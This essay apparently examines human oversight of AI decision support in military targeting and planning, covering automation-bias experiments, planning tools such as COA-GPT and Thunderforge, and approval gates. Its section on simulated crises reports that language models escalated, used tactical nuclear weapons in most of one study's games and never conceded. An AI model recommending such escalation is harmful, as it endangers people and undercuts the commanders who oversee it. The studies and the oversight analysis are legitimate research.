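In 2025 the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the US headquarters for Latin America and the Caribbean, reportedly questioned the legality of planned strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. NBC News identified him as Colonel Paul Meagher. He was particularly worried that the strikes could expose service members to legal action. Common Dreams, citing NBC, dates his warning to August, before the first strike on 2 September. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel overruled him, according to the six sources in NBC's story, which Raw Story summarised.

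The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew of the operations had raised such concerns. But according to The Daily Beast, the Wall Street Journal reported that military lawyers had given the department's leaders spoken and written opinions questioning the strikes. By the time of NBC's report in November, the strikes had killed at least 80 people.

According to The Independent, operations of this kind usually go ahead on the basis of the military lawyer's opinion. Former government lawyers writing in Just Security saw the strikes as a collapse of both military lawyers' independence and the deference officials once gave them. That deference was only a habit, so the administration could abandon it without changing any rule.

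Russell (2026) reports in *Command and Consequence* that the strikes were still continuing in 2026, so there is no sign that the objection changed later operations either. The objection could still matter for blame. Russell argues that no order from above can make an unlawful act lawful, and cites *Little v. Barreme*, an early case about a Navy captain who seized a ship on presidential instructions that went beyond the law. If a court ever examined the boat strikes, Meagher's warning would be evidence of what officials knew beforehand, and the Justice Department's opinion would help the officers who relied on it. The Associated Press reported in May 2026, about nine months after the warning, that the Pentagon's watchdog planned its own evaluation (cited in Russell 2026).

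On 2 September Admiral Frank Bradley sought advice from his command's top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before ordering a second strike on a boat with two survivors, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). To assign blame, an investigator would need to know what she advised and what facts she had at the time, not just that she was consulted.

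### What to record when software makes the proposal

With AI decision support, an investigator also has to reconstruct what the software displayed, which may be impossible if the supplier has since updated it. For the fuel depot, a useful record would have at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, as displayed | "Military", 95 per cent confidence, ranked 12th, with the time | Running the software again may give a different answer |
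| Data and model version | Dates of the images, model version, confidence threshold | Nobody can tell old data from a faulty model |
| Objection | An analyst's photograph of the town's delivery trucks, a request for a new image, and the time the commander opened it | Nobody can tell whether the commander knew |
| Reason for overriding it | A newer image shows army tankers loading at the depot | A careful decision looks the same as a careless one |

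Software can fill in the first two entries automatically. The commander needs to see the third before approving the strike. An analyst's objection stored in a database that the commander never opens cannot stop the strike and will only help investigators afterwards. Before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an analyst's 2019 note reportedly went unseen in this way, and users also overrode warnings about the data.

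A simple remedy is to have the software show any open objection on the approval screen and require a written reason for overriding it. The objection should also stay attached to the depot, so that it reappears if the software proposes the same site again. Engineers should see the objections too, since 30 complaints about fuel depots may point to a fault that no single complaint reveals.

Hiding the analyst's name from all but a few people, as the Dissent Channel does, would offer some protection. But a commander with ten minutes to decide may need to call the analyst, so anonymity is probably more practical for complaints about the system than for objections to a particular strike.

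### The case against recording everything

Extensive record-keeping can make decisions worse. People who expect an inquiry may write for the investigator instead of the commander. Analysts may protect themselves by objecting to anything doubtful, and commanders may answer with a stock phrase such as "military necessity outweighs concern". Frank discussion then moves to unrecorded phone calls.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, and the reviewer stopped 80 of those and 45 of the good ones. If these had been objections instead of refusals, 64 per cent of them would have been justified. Suppose that fear of blame leads reviewers to object to 95 of the wrong proposals and half of the 900 good ones. They catch more errors, but the commander has 545 objections to read, and would soon learn to dismiss them unread because only 17 per cent are justified.

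Writing entries also takes time. If three reviewers each spend two minutes per target on this, 1,000 targets take 100 of the 240 hours that the 20 reviewers in the earlier example had for all their work.

These are good reasons to keep the written part short, but they don't apply to automatic logs, which take no time from reviewers. A command could ask for written reasons only when someone objects or overrides an objection, and make explaining an override at least as much work as explaining an objection. Otherwise the paperwork becomes a reason to approve, as with Hegseth's memo on counter-drone equipment.

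## Experiments on people who check machine advice

The earlier formula for the drawbacks and benefits of review includes the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop, which can't be found in archives. Experimenters can get closer to this number because they know the right answers. They give people a task, offer some of them wrong advice from a machine, and count how many follow it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's control over an AI system. How much control the user loses depends heavily on whether they can check the answer.

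### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

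Participants then completed ten test rounds, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

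Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Many of those who kept their answer had no reason to change it, because the advice matched it.

The main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after advice from an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with quiz questions and questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, people with some exposure rely on it too much, and experts are more discerning.

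Switching doesn't always indicate automation bias, because switchers include people who corrected a mistake thanks to good advice as well as people misled by bad advice. The fall to 16 per cent could therefore mean that experts resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence. Among their switches between a right and a wrong answer, the share that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. This supports the idea that knowledge helps, but the sample included few real experts, since only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions perfectly.

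People who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers after more than 25 per cent of the algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by about two percentage points overall, but made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. Good test results may therefore do little to persuade sceptical officers.

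### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They measured errors only in rounds where an algorithm gave advice and participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

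| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The totals behind these percentages match the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, right or wrong. Only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds should have contained wrong advice, so 3.9 per cent is not the share of wrong advice they followed. A separate regression covers only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across both groups and adjusts for differences between participants. It estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The paper's overall switching rates are a different measure, since they also include the harder rounds and advice from human analysts.

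The aversion figures are less informative. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 of those, or almost nine times out of ten. It is hard to believe that they ignored good advice so often. The measure counts everyone who did not switch answers, probably including many cadets who already had the right one. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias therefore seems weak, although aversion can be dangerous, as they argue using the example of the 1988 Vincennes shootdown.

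The automation bias figures also do not measure the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose cadets identify 77 of 100 aircraft correctly by themselves, as they did in practice, and then receive wrong advice on all 100. If they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one on 8 aircraft, they end with 69 correct answers and 31 errors, 23 of which they had made unaided and the advice only confirmed. With the public's practice score of 52 per cent and 18 switches, only 34 correct answers would remain. The cadets still do much better than the public, but they miss nearly four times as many errors as the 8 per cent figure suggests.

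### Does training explain the difference?

Defense One (2026) took the experiment as reassuring evidence that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. Kahn and colleagues also think West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making probably helps, but they concede they cannot prove it, because they did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets took the test in May 2025 and the public in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person has probably not learned enough about AI since then to matter. The first point is true of identifying aircraft but not of deciding whether to trust an algorithm, which the 2023 paper links to familiarity with AI. The cadets were also more often male and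 more likely to have studied science or engineering, and they had passed the academy's selection process. The public sample came from nine countries.

The gap in practice scores, 77 per cent against 52 per cent, suggests that skill may explain the result, because people who are good at recognising aircraft have less reason to listen to an adviser. But the cadets' advantage remains when the regression controls for practice scores, which counts against skill as the whole explanation. If lessons about AI were the main reason for the cadets' success, people who knew more about AI should have done better, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the same regression. General military training, selection or more effort could also explain the result.

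A more convincing test would randomly assign some cadets to take a course on automation bias before the experiment and others to take it afterwards. The experiment took cadets a median of 12 minutes, so this would require little extra time.

The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook what the machine did not flag. This is a serious gap for targeting, because a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong labels may still approve a strike if the software correctly labels a fuel depot as military but does not flag the families next door.

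### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have more experience than cadets and more influence over how a force uses AI. Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate imaginary products with randomly varied features and the researcher estimates how much each feature affects the rating. Each officer rated nine versions of a new military AI technology, which differed in purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and five other features.

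Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, which was two or fewer. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shares control with a person. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than systems with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Whether an adversary used the same technology made no clear difference.

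These results count against the idea that officers accept whatever a machine offers. Some may trust machines too little, like the officer who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

But the survey measured the trust officers reported, not how they behave when reviewing machine advice. The officers had no advice to check and could not make a mistake. They also knew how many civilians each system would kill, whereas a real reviewer has only an estimate, perhaps from the same software. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, although its scenario was about army forces using a new technology in a large war. In his summary for the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he says the question was about willingness to work with such technology on the battlefield.

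### When the right answer is not visible

People in the aircraft test can check the advice against a picture, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had to rely on memory. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried and rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

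When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67.3 per cent in the second, which had 423. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. People still reversed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time when one version of the machine showed its advice only in a text box, so a humanlike appearance was not the main reason for the reversals.

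The participants who deferred to the robot were not necessarily careless. They were unsure of their own memory and, in the second experiment, rated the robot as considerably better at the task than themselves, so it made sense to defer. That belief was false, but no one told them which answers had been right, so they had little chance to find out. Analysts are in a similar position if they never learn whether the software had identified their past targets correctly.

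Some military judgments have no agreed answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. In an imaginary war, the cadets chose among five options ranging from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. The robot persuaded 20 of its 41 cadets to change their answer and the human persuaded 10 of 21, almost the same proportion.

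When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and about half of the 30 ended up where they had started. No comparison group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The result is still a concern for anyone who relies on a lawyer or commander to judge proportionality after reading a recommendation, because that judgment may depend on which consideration they read last.

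Other evidence points towards too little trust in machine advice. *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) highlights in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a real targeting system, making them the most realistic test discussed here. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

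Part of this could be good judgment. A soldier may agree that the software has found a real target and still refuse because the strike would kill too many people nearby. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to reverse their answer if they had first identified civilians. People may defer to a machine much more readily on a question of fact than when it recommends killing.

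### Which remedies work?

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Participants in both aircraft experiments and in Holbrook's and Tossell's experiments did this, yet many still changed their answers. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so their results cannot be used to measure how much the precaution helped. Recording the first judgment does at least leave a record of what the advice changed.

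Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

A first judgment may also become less independent over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* compared people who had worked with a biased AI to people who had not. Those who had used the AI kept making its kind of mistake after the experimenters took it away, and in one experiment they showed no improvement over the later trials. An analyst who has read the software's labels for a year might call the depot "military" before seeing today's label. Rotating analysts through work without the software, or asking someone who doesn't use it, might help.

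The West Point cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of good calibration. This was a sensible response to what the cadets were told, but the experimenters had randomised the accuracy of the advice separately, so the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other. Such a description is useful only if it is true of the case at hand. These experiments also did not test a confidence score for each answer, such as "95 per cent military", which a reviewer of the depot would see.

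Explanations have mixed effects. In *Black Box Warfare*, features that explained the system's output reduced aversion. This helps when the recommendations are good, but an explanation may also persuade people to accept bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt users to check the output, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the depot, a link to the dated photographs of tanker trucks would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the model classified the trucks as military.

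Holding people accountable for their accuracy seems promising. In a simulated flight study published in 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This fits the earlier finding that pairs of monitors did better when each expected feedback on their own work. To avoid the defensive objections described earlier, a command would have to hold reviewers accountable for wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

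### From an aircraft to a strike file

One part of review is checking a label against a picture, as when an analyst compares the "military" label with a clear photograph of the depot. A task that takes seconds and has a visible right answer is a reasonable model of that part. The cadets' results suggest that trained people can resist many wrong labels even in a hurry, and they might do better with several minutes.

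The comparison is weaker when the analyst cannot answer the question from the photograph. To tell whether the trucks serve the army or the town, the analyst may need an intercepted message that he or she cannot read. Holbrook's participants are a closer match for that case because they could not check either. Deciding whether the fuel is worth the danger to the families next door requires a value judgment, as in Tossell's dilemma. A real file can raise all three questions, and several people review it.

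Another difference is that the advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, whereas a useful targeting system should be wrong much less often. Rarer errors may make reviewers less alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

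To find out how reviewers perform in those conditions, a command could plant wrong files among ordinary ones at a realistic rate. If 2 per cent of the files were wrong, a test with 50 wrong files would need 2,500 files. At 14.4 minutes each, reviewing them would take 600 hours, or two and a half days' work for the 20 reviewers in the earlier example.

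## Trials of planning software that generates options

Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments had one recommendation to accept or ignore, whereas planning software gives a commander several complete plans at once. US Air Force officers say this gives the commander more choice. Whether it does depends on how much the plans differ and whether the commander can change the mission the software used to generate them.

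### From a mission statement to a list of options

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early tool of this kind. Goecks and Waytowich built it at the US Army Research Laboratory on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest language models. Its standing instructions assign it the role of a commander's assistant and include excerpts from military doctrine on manoeuvres such as flank attacks and area defence.

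The commander supplies a mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their positions. In the test mission, the force had to cross a river, destroy all enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The terrain description gave the names and coordinates of four bridges. Within seconds the model writes several options, each with a name, a short summary and one order for every friendly unit. A unit can move to a point and fight anything it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit. The tool also draws the orders as arrows on a map.

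The commander picks an option and uses ordinary language to ask for changes. Once the commander approves the final version, the tool simulates the battle and reports the likely losses. This reverses the usual order, in which the staff wargames the options before the commander chooses. A commander who dislikes the predicted losses could start again, but would have no such figures for the other options.

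Goecks and Waytowich tested the tool in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. For each version of the tool, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. The game involves little chance, so the 50 runs are not much more informative than five. A plan earned ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, with ten deducted for every friendly unit lost or driven back across a bridge. The best version scored on average 3.4 per cent less than a human expert. It also lost more friendly units, perhaps because the expert could adjust orders throughout the battle while the tool gave each unit a single order at the start.

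The scoring did not account for civilians. The researchers also wrote the human feedback in advance and used the same two messages for every plan, one of which told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. This made the comparison fair, but the trial therefore could not show when a commander would reject a plan.

The Army still uses COA-GPT for research. Soldiers tried it at a large exercise in California in July 2026, where leaders could draw on a shared map to show what they wanted, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory hopes to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement contains no results.

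*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a newer design that automates more of the staff's work. A language model extracts the assigned tasks from a higher headquarters' order and infers others, such as securing the road to a hill that the unit has to capture. Other programs combine map layers for roads, rivers and high ground with weather data. A generative model then uses enemy doctrine and recent sightings to estimate where unseen enemy units are. The system writes several plans that the enemy might follow and selects the most likely. It then generates friendly plans, simulates each one against that enemy plan, and compares them on criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. It recommends the "optimal" plan and explains its strengths and weaknesses.

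The design is untested, and each stage depends on the earlier ones. If the software wrongly predicts that the enemy will defend a certain bridge, all the friendly plans could share that mistake. The terrain analysis includes hospitals and heritage sites, but the criteria that Park and colleagues name for comparing plans do not, so a plan that endangers a hospital could still rank first.

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for Brazil's armed forces that includes an explicit veto point. A coordinating program divides a request among AI agents, which are programs that can query databases and use other software on their own. Any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons stops at a human-approval gate and takes effect only if a person authorises it.

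| Commander's power | COA-GPT | Park and colleagues | Braga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the aims | Rewrite the mission or add constraints | No editing step; a model extracts the aims from a superior's order | Change the request or the priorities |
| Reject or change one option | Choose another, or ask for changes | Final choice is the commander's; no procedure for changes | Reject it at the gate |
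| Reject the whole set | No separate step, but the commander can start again | No separate step | Refuse every option at the gate |
| Ask for others | In ordinary language | No separate step | Make a new request |

In all three designs, commanders keep the authority to reject every option, but the screen layout affects how easy this is. If the screen shows three options and three "approve" buttons, a commander who wants none of them has to leave the program and explain the delay to waiting staff. A fourth button could let the commander reject all three and enter a reason, which the program would add to the instructions for the next attempt.

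### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025, the US Air Force compared human and machine plans in three trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The second trial, held that summer in Las Vegas, involved matching aircraft and weapons to targets that had already been identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI and had two weeks to build tools for them. Human crews produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as many per minute.

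Some of the software's options would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that ran the trials, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. A reviewer could easily miss such an error, because the weapon would be a sensible choice on a clear day. Claude attributed the problem partly to the two-week schedule and expected later versions to improve, but he wanted a person to check the options for the foreseeable future.

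The official account is more favourable. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses), rates the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case it mentions, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, although one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Claude's remarks don't contradict the comparison with human performance, since human crews make mistakes too, but the article does not give the crews' validity rate.

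The same article reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of the solutions in a list of 300 were valid, the list would contain 90 unworkable plans. A commander who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to review the list.

The third trial, in September 2025, favoured the software much more clearly. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on harder problems, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's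 options were viable.

This comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. Suppose that seven equally good tools each produced 30 options and that, in the long run, 85 per cent of their options were viable. The highest score among the seven would average about 93 per cent, because one tool would usually be lucky. The Air Force would have to test the winner again on new problems to find out how good it is.

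The human participants also faced unfamiliar problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said he had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, and people forgot or misremembered some of the contents. The company with the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use, which a headquarters at war might not have time to do.

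The simulation mostly left out weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The third trial may therefore have been a poor test of whether the tools still failed to account for clouds, the fault Claude had described.

The result still matters because war produces unfamiliar problems, and a program that stores every missile's range has an advantage over a tired officer. If people in a hurry write workable plans only half the time, checking a good machine plan could be safer than writing one from scratch. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which suggests that operators expected to edit them.

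The Air Force judged the options itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the judges were, what rules they used, whether they knew which options came from software, or how many options and operators the figures cover. "Viable" also means only that a plan would work, and people can object to a workable plan for other reasons, as Stimson did to bombing Kyoto. The trial covered one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

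### What language models recommend in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. In each game, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 turns and chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games per model from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, but nuclear attacks were rare. In the neutral games, GPT-3.5's average score on the study's escalation scale rose from about 10 to 26.

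In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by OpenAI models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the discussion. The simulated players also argued far too little, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

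In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to give in, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Planning software might also become more aggressive if an officer types that the commander needs an answer by noon.

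Park and colleagues take Payne's results as a sign that language models could become important in wargaming. They also describe simulations of the conflict between Iran and Israel in which models compared attacks and responses, but they do not report the number of games or the rate of escalation.

These games give some idea of which options a model might list, but not which ones a staff would approve. In Rivera's and Payne's games, nobody could stop the model's choice from taking effect, and the next turn began from the consequences. In a headquarters, a lawyer or commander might object to the first dangerous option, and the later ones might never arise. A model playing the leader of an invented country also has a different task from a planning tool that works within a commander's guidance. Lamparth's experts made their own choices but never saw the models' choices, so the study cannot show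 whether a recommendation would have changed their minds.

Advice can change people's minds, as it did for half of the cadets in Tossell's moral dilemma. Officers might not always reject an aggressive plan, and they might not accept one just because it came from a computer. The obvious next experiment would be to show a military staff the options from Payne's games.

### Thunderforge and Agent Network

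The Pentagon is already building option-generating tools for its headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. Defense One (2025) reported that the system would go to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and that Microsoft and the defence company Anduril would provide other parts of it.

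Thunderforge is intended to draft operations plans and orders, automatically wargame courses of action, and compare their advantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The same system would therefore write the options and assess them. If it underestimates the enemy's air defences, it may propose a flight through them and predict that the flight will succeed. A separate wargame, with different data and people playing the enemy, would be more likely to expose the error.

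The Maritime Executive reported that the developers say the agents will always work under human oversight. This could mean that an officer approves every plan or merely that someone watches the system run. The greatest benefit may be the time saved on gathering logistics data for an operation, which can take hundreds of hours on old systems. Automating that work would leave staff officers more time to criticise the plans.

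Indo-Pacific Command arranged to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff faces a simulated enemy, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The only performance figure so far comes from publicity for a Scale AI e-book, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Planning teams supposedly completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary attributes the figure to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization", so it is best treated as a seller's claim. The figure also covers only mission analysis, in which staff work to understand the mission before they write any options.

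On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a broader project, Agent Network. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project, which builds on Palantir's command software and technology from a newer company, Lumbra. The department promises rigorous testing and says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include predictive targeting and that people will have supervisory roles.

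A tool that scans all the time could affect decisions more than one that waits for a request. An officer has to ask COA-GPT for a plan, so someone has already decided that the situation needs one. If Agent Network, which scans all the time, presents three ways to strike a convoy, the commander can refuse them all but may spend the time comparing strikes instead of asking whether the convoy matters. The commander cannot respond to an event that the agents did not flag, but the agents may detect a real danger that the staff would have missed.

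The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved two months earlier warns, in an appendix quoted by The Straits Times, that automation does not replace "human thinking or proactive communications". For example, phoning someone who knows why a convoy is moving might be more useful than generating another option for striking it.

### Does a longer list widen the commander's choice?

A longer list of options can help. Software removes much of the work that limits American staffs to about three options. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support such as refuelling. A program that tries hundreds of routes would probably find the safest one, which a tired staff might overlook.

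Software can also generate an option that the staff would prefer not to offer. The commander in the agenda-control example could ask it for the smallest strike that would stop fuel deliveries for a week and get an answer in seconds. A junior officer would not have to spend a day on a plan that the chief of staff dislikes.

However, a list of 300 ways to strike the depot includes no alternatives to striking it. Operation Northwoods offered nine pretexts for invading Cuba because Lansdale had asked for pretexts. If an officer enters "destroy the coastal batteries" as the mission, the software will probably suggest many ways to destroy them and may never suggest escorting the convoys instead. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, warns that AI can exclude moral, human and contextual factors. Adding more options will not restore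 those factors if the software generates and scores every option in the same way.

A long list also gives its ranking more influence over the commander's choice. A commander with half an hour, who needs five minutes to understand each plan, can consider six. If the software generates 300, its ranking effectively eliminates 98 per cent of them before the commander sees any.

The ranking may favour faulty plans. If the software ignores clouds, plans that use infrared weapons will look more reliable than they are and rise towards the top. At the 97 per cent viability rate of the best DASH tool, a list of 300 would contain nine unworkable plans, enough to fill all six places. The average quality of the list would then be a poor guide to the quality of the options the commander considers.

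More options probably give commanders more choice about how to carry out a mission, but may distract them from deciding whether to carry it out. The DASH trials cannot settle this because they scored the plans rather than the decisions commanders made with them.

A fairly small experiment could test whether the number of options, or who wrote them, affects how often commanders reject the whole set. Officers playing the commander would all face the same crisis for 30 minutes. Each would be randomly assigned a list of 3 or 30 options, written by either a human staff or software. The researchers would prepare the lists beforehand, so the human staff could take weeks to write its 30. The mission would be a mistake, for a reason that a careful reader could find in the briefing papers. For example, an ally might be ready to close its ports to the force after any strike. The right response would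 be to reject every option and ask for something else.

If 50 per cent of officers did this with a short list and only 20 per cent with a long one, about 40 officers in each of the four groups, or 160 in total, would usually be enough to detect the difference. To test long lists fairly, the officers should also face a second crisis with a sound mission and one excellent option that staffs tend to overlook. Some of the other options should have hidden faults, such as relying on an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

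Braga and colleagues propose recording how often people override the software and how long they take to approve its recommendations. Like approval rates, these figures are hard to interpret in a real headquarters. They would be much more useful in this experiment, because the researchers would know which options deserved approval. Giving half of the officers a button to reject the whole set of options would also test whether a small change to the screen makes officers more willing to refuse.

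## Review in targeting systems already in use

The Air Force could score the options from its DASH trials afterwards, but in a war hardly anyone outside the armed forces can check a targeting decision. The public evidence on human review is therefore mostly what people say about it. Official statements usually describe the rules well but are a poor guide to how closely staffs follow them. Named witnesses put their reputations behind their accounts, though many of them built or commanded the systems they describe. Anonymous officers can be franker, but outsiders can't easily test what they report. Researchers often have to infer the quality of review from the speed of the strikes.

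### From a detection to a commander's queue

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of the system's workflow, drawing on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 data sources on one map. Image-recognition models scan the drone and satellite feeds and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue boxes mark no-strike zones, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues.

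An analyst reviews the label the software gives a detection. A user can then select the detection as a target, and the software proposes aircraft or weapons that could attack it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), the software also passes a request up the chain of command for approval. After that, a user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

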